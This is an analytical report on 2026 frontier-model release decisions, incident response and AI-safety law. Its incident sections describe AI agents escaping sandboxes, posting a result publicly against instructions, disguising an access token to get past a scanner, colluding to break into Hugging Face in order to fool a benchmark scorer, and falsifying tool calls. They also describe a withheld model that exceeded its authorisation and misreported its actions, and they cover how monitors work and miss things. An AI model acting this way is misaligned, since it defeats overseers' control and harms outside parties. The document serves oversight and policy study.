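Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, describes a model that could autonomously find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In the card, Anthropic gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not making it generally available.

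Cybersecurity is not among the policy's four thresholds, so no rule required the limited release. The card says that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, that statement started an argument over whether the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have found a specific danger that called for a limited release, rather than the general kind of risk that the policy covers. Both views can be true, and Anthropic had clarified five days before the announcement that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. With Mythos, it used similar freedom over a release. But because Anthropic acted on its own judgement, it could decide differently next time, and outsiders would have no rule to hold it to.

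Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) names Microsoft and Apple among the companies with access. The idea is that a browser's maker, for example, can use the model to find and fix a flaw before criminals have a similar tool. Anthropic also said it would use what it learned to shape the release of later models and their safeguards.

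The public could read a 244-page card, which Anthropic corrected twice in the following week, and a risk report with some passages removed. Anthropic showed those passages to an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and other technical employees. It said some external reviewers would also see them, and it would ask every reviewer whether the removals were appropriate. Nobody outside the programme could try the model. Ars Technica was openly unsure whether the claims about the model's abilities were true, and calling a product too dangerous to sell also promotes it. Still, the makers of the affected software can confirm a reported flaw, an outside check that is usually missing for claims about a model's good behaviour.

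The policy did contain one firm duty. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of missing its own deadline. Whether Anthropic met the deadline matters less than who may use the model, but outsiders can check it against the policy's text.

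### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold reached and a release

OpenAI took 27 days from its first public warning about Astra to the release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity; paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold |
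| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release and published the system card |

The pause was also OpenAI's response to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence of Astra's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built a full attack on a well-protected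 browser. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a well-protected operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the published examples describe only a few systems. OpenAI evidently relied on expert judgement to make up the difference, and judged cautiously. The August announcement was also cautious. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before it published and tightened its controls without waiting for a firm finding.

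OpenAI was less strict about the duty to halt. Read literally, the framework required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. It can argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical in August, and that the safeguards existed by the time it did. That reading is defensible, but it allows a developer to keep working on a model during the weeks when it suspects the model has reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI also seems to have worked out what Critical safeguards should involve when it had a nearly finished product that needed them, which is when a company has the strongest motive to set a standard it can meet.

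The safeguards address both criminal misuse of Astra and unauthorised action by the model itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added classifiers and applied stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It first opened advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To limit unauthorised action, monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action, but a task that runs through the API just stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so companies that run long jobs overnight should plan for it. In its own research, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

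In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the case for release also depends on the classifiers, account checks and monitors. As with the injection tests, OpenAI gave no threshold that the results had to meet.

Readers could check this decision better than the other two. They had three announcements before the release and a long card on release day, including the alignment results that OpenAI relied on. They couldn't repeat the expert tests, because the default version of Astra blocks such work, but OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws found in its V8 test to the software's maintainers, who can confirm them.

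Nine weeks later, OpenAI released a second model at the same level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers received it, and that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated highly severe. Under the 2025 framework, development might have to stop at the Critical level, but by November OpenAI was selling products at that level under restrictions.

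### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its conduct

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Jain told The Wall Street Journal, in passages quoted by thezvi, that the new model was more often dishonest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. Jain also said it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

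The two faults are worse together, because a user who knows that an agent exceeded its authorisation can undo the damage or change a password. If the agent gives a false account of its work, the user may not find out until something else goes wrong.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at what OpenAI calls avoiding laziness, meaning it gave up less easily when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's backup failed, and the server denies the agent access to one of the logs. A lazy agent reports that it could not finish. An overreaching agent finds an administrator's password in another folder and uses it. A good agent reads the logs it is allowed to read, then asks for access to the last one. Training that rewards finishing the task will discourage giving up, but it can easily encourage using the password without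 permission, unless the grader also checks how the agent finished the task.

No capability threshold required OpenAI to withhold the model. The Preparedness Framework treats a model's bad conduct mainly as a threat to safeguards. If testers find that a model at the High or Critical level tends to undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold despite that tendency. OpenAI instead cited a "bar" for safety and alignment, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. The company still hopes to use the same base model for further training, so parts of GPT-6.1 Astra may reach customers in a later product.

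The public had a statement and some interviews but no card with test results. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, looked for a way around a barrier in 19% of runs in one test. Nobody outside the company can say whether Astra's successor did so in 22% or 60% of runs, so customers can't work out what standard a model must meet for release.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the working rule may be that a new model must not behave clearly worse than the last one. That would be a sensible minimum, but it would allow old weaknesses to persist, and the same rate of overreach does more damage when an agent is more capable and has more access.

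### Evidence of ability and evidence of conduct

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws | The same kind of ability, plus tests of conduct and safeguards | Worse conduct than GPT-6 Astra |
| Rule | None that required it | Critical threshold in cybersecurity | A "bar" with no published figure |
| Decision | Selected defenders only | Release with restricted cybersecurity functions and added monitoring | No release |
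| Public record | Card and redacted risk report | Announcements and card | Statement and interviews |

A single success can prove an ability, so one working attack on the browser showed that Astra could build one, however often it failed. Judging a model's conduct requires knowing how often it misbehaves, and recorded failures are much stronger evidence about that than clean runs. OpenAI therefore had firmer evidence for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than for trusting GPT-6 Astra, whose release depended partly on tests in which nothing went wrong. Given that weaker evidence, it was reasonable to add monitors to the released model.

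In both decisions that rested on judgement, the developer was more careful than its framework required, while the clearest rule turned out to be flexible. This is weak evidence that judgement works better than rules, because the public mostly hears about judgement when it leads to caution. A developer that talks itself into releasing a doubtful model doesn't announce that it nearly held it back. The advantage of a published threshold is that outsiders know in advance when to expect an explanation, as they did when OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical model.

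The model that failed has the least documentation, although other developers could probably learn the most from its failures. OpenAI could publish a two-page card for a withheld model, with the tests it failed, the rates for both versions, the number of runs and a few redacted transcripts. This would reveal little that attackers could use, since they have no access to the model. It would also help customers judge later products trained from the same base.

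### Self-grading, competition and saturated tests

Critics of both frameworks complain that developers grade themselves. OpenAI's advisers work for OpenAI, and its leadership can overrule them. Anthropic's goals for its safety work have the same problem. In February, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. Its August risk report also included a review by Claude, which might catch errors but is hardly independent.

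Anthropic addresses this with outside review. Under its policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. However, a full review is required only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Some outsiders do look at the substance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That is more useful than simple approval because it shows which parts of the argument need work. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead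 to better AI regulation?* (2026), Anthropic has also given six outside researchers the same access as employees.

The people who oversee a decision may have money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could cloud a decision to delay a risky model. The Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to postpone a release for more tests. Dissolution is unlikely because it requires so much agreement, but the threat of it might be enough to influence the Trust.

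A second complaint is that the rules loosen when competitors move ahead. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, it will lose its ability to do safety research and the least careful developers will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

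The argument about pace is reasonable up to a point, but if every developer adopts it, each can point to the others and none has to stop. It also requires each company to judge its competitors' safeguards from outside, with an obvious interest in finding them weak. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, sees the new policy as one sign that the company has given up its commitment to stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including the delay to Mythos, and conceded that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. His reply shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but voluntary sacrifices don't bind the company when it would rather go ahead, as a commitment would. OpenAI had a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI had room to skip a version, although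 Anthropic held a strong position with Opus 5.5 at the time.

The third problem is a technical one: developers increasingly have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold after their tests have stopped being informative. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure how far its abilities went beyond it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out its threshold for AI research had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that safety would not depend on that judgement alone. OpenAI similarly treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act. Both responses are sound because they reduce the harm that a wrong judgement about the threshold could cause.

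Anthropic has since defined the AI research threshold more precisely, but the new definition is still difficult to apply. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. By the time the data are clear, the models responsible may have been in use inside the company for months. Anthropic can also act when it expects such a doubling, which avoids the delay but again relies on subjective judgement.

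Expert judgement will have to replace some of the saturated tests, and developers can make that judgement easier to check. Before testing its next model, OpenAI could list ten well-protected systems and state how many the model must compromise, in how many days and with how much human help, to count as Critical. Outside experts could then debate these criteria before anyone knew which ones would delay a launch.

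## Using logs after release and after an incident

Once customers use a model, its logs include situations that no tester thought of. Before release, the email agent's developer listed events that would defeat its safety case, such as the agent sending out private data without a confirmation. After release, someone has to look for those events in the logs, know whom to tell, and have the authority to act.

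### A procedure for the email agent

The developer should keep logging what it logged in the tests, and also log each safeguard's decisions and what customers do. If a customer confirms forty payments in a row, each within a second of seeing it, the confirmation screen no longer protects her, and the developer can learn this only from the log. The developer also needs a separate record of network traffic, so staff can compare what the agent reported with what it sent.

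| Event | Who looks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores a hidden instruction | An analyst, in a weekly sample | The developer updates its estimate of how often attacks occur |
| The agent follows a hidden instruction until a confirmation stops it | A security analyst, the same day | Testers add the attack to their set and rerun the test |
| The agent sends private data without a confirmation | The engineer on call, within 15 minutes | The engineer turns the feature off; the head of safety reopens the release decision |
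| The agent tries to get round an access limit, though nobody attacked it | The engineer on call, within 15 minutes | The same, even if the attempt fails |
| Someone plans to change the model, its tools or its system prompt | The head of safety, before the change | Testers repeat the affected tests |

The on-call engineer should be able to turn a feature off alone, at any hour. Turning it back on should require approval from a second person outside the product team and a written explanation of why the agent behaved as it did. The explanation is needed because the agent may look for another security gap after the first one is fixed.

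When the developer reopens a decision, the card is usually out of date too. It needs a dated entry, like those in the Astra card's log, stating what happened and what has changed for customers. OpenAI (2026) similarly added updates, dated 29 July and 26 August, to the top of its first public notice about the Hugging Face attack, dated 21 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that revising an account is normal and that the real failure would be to revise it without telling anyone.

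### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI followed much of this procedure with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model soon misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

One failure happened while the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules ask for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI closed the submission quickly but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the method, and a series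 of later records built on it.

Another time, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model disguised the token to get it past the scanner and told the user why. Each step could have passed a check on its own, so OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess the likely result of the whole sequence of actions.

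OpenAI paused access and built new adversarial tests from the recorded failures. It had also noticed that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. A new monitor follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment seems generous, because one missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also warns that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice, so chance may explain part of the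 improvement.

OpenAI restored limited access under monitoring and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running in those evaluations.

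### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of runs of the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. OpenAI kept the agents in separate sandboxes but let them install software from a shared internal repository, where they learned to leave each other messages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists warning signs that staff saw for weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
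|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the repository | They rebuilt the repository and closed the known hole; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
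| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because the responders found the right cause and still let the run continue. They needed a rule to stop a run when agents make unauthorised contact with each other, and a duty to tell someone senior; more logging would not have helped them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. In July, staff repaired the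 hole but kept the same kind of agent on the same kind of task, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

The alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, some by another unreleased model from the same family as Astra. Responders then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July, confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Neither company had connected the two incidents from its own logs alone.

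OpenAI is now defining severity levels that determine which behaviours staff must escalate. It is also specifying which teams respond, who may pause the work and who may approve resuming it.

### What the investigators could read

OpenAI had its own complete records and could search millions of past runs. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher under contract to METR produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so METR and Redwood had the same access. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

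OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. All the transcripts included the unedited chain of thought. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

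They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had restricted access to, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. By comparison, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, observed that OpenAI's own report contained essentially no such excerpts.

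METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model trained for persistence, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed they knew this was outside their task.

The accounts differ on why the agents broke into another company. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents wanted answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for clues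 about how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents probably had no need to break in.

METR's explanation is more convincing because it is based on the agents' messages and reasoning, and because many agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. It also fits OpenAI's figures, which show that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive a scorer. Removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding such behaviour in training might help.

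At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Investigators should therefore check transcripts against network records.

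The investigators were also unsure of some of their own analysis. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewing agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that some had deliberately misled it. METR also could not establish why a large share of the agents under investigation stopped at the same moment on 12 July, or whether agents later altered the message board. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has estimated that a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging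 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the incident also raised the question of whether its release was still justified. OpenAI responded with a test built after the attack. In that test, OpenAI's production instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This result is reassuring for customers who keep those instructions, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

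### Replaying the incident through newer monitors

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation. Most traffic passes only through lightweight probes of the model's activations. If a probe flags something, another model reads the recent work, and an investigating agent may then review the whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person.

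In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through this system. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a check of this result. It is also unclear which event OpenAI counts as the escape. In OpenAI's August chronology, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the breach, so OpenAI probably measured the 30 minutes from a later event.

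The replay is good evidence that the monitors would catch the same agents doing the same things. It overstates how well they would perform in an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying this one. If the email agent's developer responds to the leaked login code by flagging every web address that contains a code, the new rule will catch the leak every time it is replayed, but it will miss an agent that puts the code in the title of a calendar invitation.

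The July attack was also unusually easy to notice. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging any one agent would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 700, if the chances are independent, but it would miss a lone agent 99% of the time. A live agent might also write down less of its reasoning if it knew it was being watched, whereas a recorded agent can't react. Finally, a replay doesn't show how people would respond to an alert. On 27 June, the responders had a correct alert and decided not to stop the run.

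Developers could get a fairer estimate by withholding some incidents from the team that builds the monitors, or by using records of another developer's incident. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts but has not published the detection rates. METR and Redwood tested the monitoring as it stood before the expansion and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has closed.

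A live case in September provides better evidence than the replay, because the monitors had to detect an escape that nobody had recorded in advance and a person had to respond. During a training run, a model used a network configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

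But this was a single case, and OpenAI had spent two months preparing specifically for an escape to the internet. One detection in one known case is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 2.5%. The count also leaves out any escapes that the monitors missed. OpenAI has a sensible way to look for them, which is to have the reviewing model also check a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If the reviewer found 3 serious cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that there were about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. Outsiders would learn more from that estimate, if OpenAI published it, than from another replay.

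### Costs and gaps

Help Net Security reports that monitoring takes 20% more computing power, so agent work that costs €100,000 without monitoring would cost about €120,000 with it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is an overstatement because the monitor uses one-sixth of the total, and only where monitoring applies. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost directly to customers.

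Staff time is probably harder to expand than computing power. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests. A more sensitive monitor can easily raise more alerts than staff can review. With a million sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 20 people working full-time.

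OpenAI pages a responder at any hour only for alerts from frontier training, Diario TI reports. Alerts from other work wait for office hours, and those from internal use of Codex don't page anyone. The Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation late on a Friday evening in California, so a similar alert today might wait until Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help at night, though it would sometimes stop harmless work.

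Customers' logs also contain other people's private messages. For outside users, OpenAI monitors tool use by models above its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but it does not routinely send cases to its staff. The system can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive an automatic alert. The monitoring covers tool use through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, another way to connect software to OpenAI's models. Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. Those customers should keep their own logs and name someone to read the alerts.

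The email agent's developer could compromise by keeping tool calls, destinations and safeguard verdicts for a year but deleting message text after 30 days unless a monitor had flagged the session. The developer should tell customers about this policy before they connect a mailbox. The policy would make a slow attack that nobody noticed for two months harder to reconstruct, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for not storing everyone's mail.

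An open-weight model has no central log, because its developer can't see what the model does on other people's computers. The developer learns of a failure only if a user reports it or the damage becomes public. It can then publish a dated warning and a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working. A company that runs such a model should assume that nobody else is keeping a record, and before connecting the model to anything important, it should decide who will read its own log.

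## Legal duties and outside checks on the record

Public authorities now have a legal right to some of the records that large AI developers keep. The European Union and California require these developers to document how they assess severe risks, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with similar limits on size |
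| What they must write | A safety framework and a report on each covered model | A framework, a transparency report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | A framework and transparency reports |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries and incident reports | The public; a state office gets incident reports |
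| Deadlines | Model report by the time the model goes on the market; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
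| Start | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws use the number of training operations, the calculations a developer runs to train a model, as a rough measure of the model's power. The European code is voluntary. Signing it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that refuse have to convince the AI Office by other means.

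For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum penalty is €600 million in Europe, but only $1 million per violation in California. The Californian law probably has more effect through publication than through penalties, because customers and journalists can read the transparency reports. In Europe, the fullest account goes to a regulator, which can ask follow-up questions, but the public may get only a summary.

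These laws don't cover most of what could go wrong with the email agent. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agent's developer would have to look to other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which generally give a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator.

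Even a serious security failure may not be reportable under SB 53. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring also qualifies, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

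Illinois SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, whereas California requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators. An auditor who returns every year can compare what a developer promised with what it did. If the email agent's developer had promised that an engineer would look at every serious alert within 15 minutes, an auditor could pick 50 of those alerts at random and check the timestamps. This is one of the easier checks to do well because the auditor doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is.

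### One document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller framework under the European code. OpenAI still uses its separate Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI therefore has legal duties over some risks that its own framework would not cover. The legal framework also adds a category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI hasn't yet defined levels for this category and believes that monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand.

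For cybersecurity, the legal framework has three tiers, and the upper two closely match the High and Critical thresholds. The tiers for loss of control are more exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it performs about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by people or programs that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's monitoring tests on Astra are directly relevant to this tier, but the framework doesn't define how often a model has to escape detection to count as reliable.

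Before a release, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that conclusion. The email agent's developer also listed what would defeat its safety case. OpenAI then writes a model report, which also serves as its California transparency report, and publishes details in a system card or similar document.

For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the report's basis has been materially weakened, for example by further training, a riskier use or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip this update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases models often enough that it could use this exception repeatedly. The new model would get its own report, but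 customers still using the old model would be relying on an outdated one.

The framework is more precise about responsibility than about evidence, and it specifies almost nothing about what result would stop a release. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. OpenAI promises to assess the framework every year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But it says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input, and it describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment". It also promises to report incidents within the required deadlines but doesn't state what they are.

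### When a card becomes a legal statement

A false statement in a legally required document can cost the developer money. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, must also consider US securities law, which punishes misleading statements to investors.

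This should make developers more careful, but it can also make them vaguer. Suppose the email agent's developer drafts the sentence "The agent resists hidden instructions." A lawyer would point out that attackers took control in 6 of 600 scenarios and might suggest "We have taken steps to reduce the likelihood that the agent follows hidden instructions." Hardly any test result could make the new sentence false, which makes it safer for the company but useless to a customer.

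A better answer to the lawyer is to publish the test result as a count. "Attackers with ten attempts took control in 6 of 600 scenarios" is accurate. If the developer describes the test honestly, it also carries less legal risk than either general statement, because the risk comes mostly from broad conclusions.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention requirement is valuable because investigators can compare what the developer knew with what it published after an incident occurs.

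### California's suit against OpenAI

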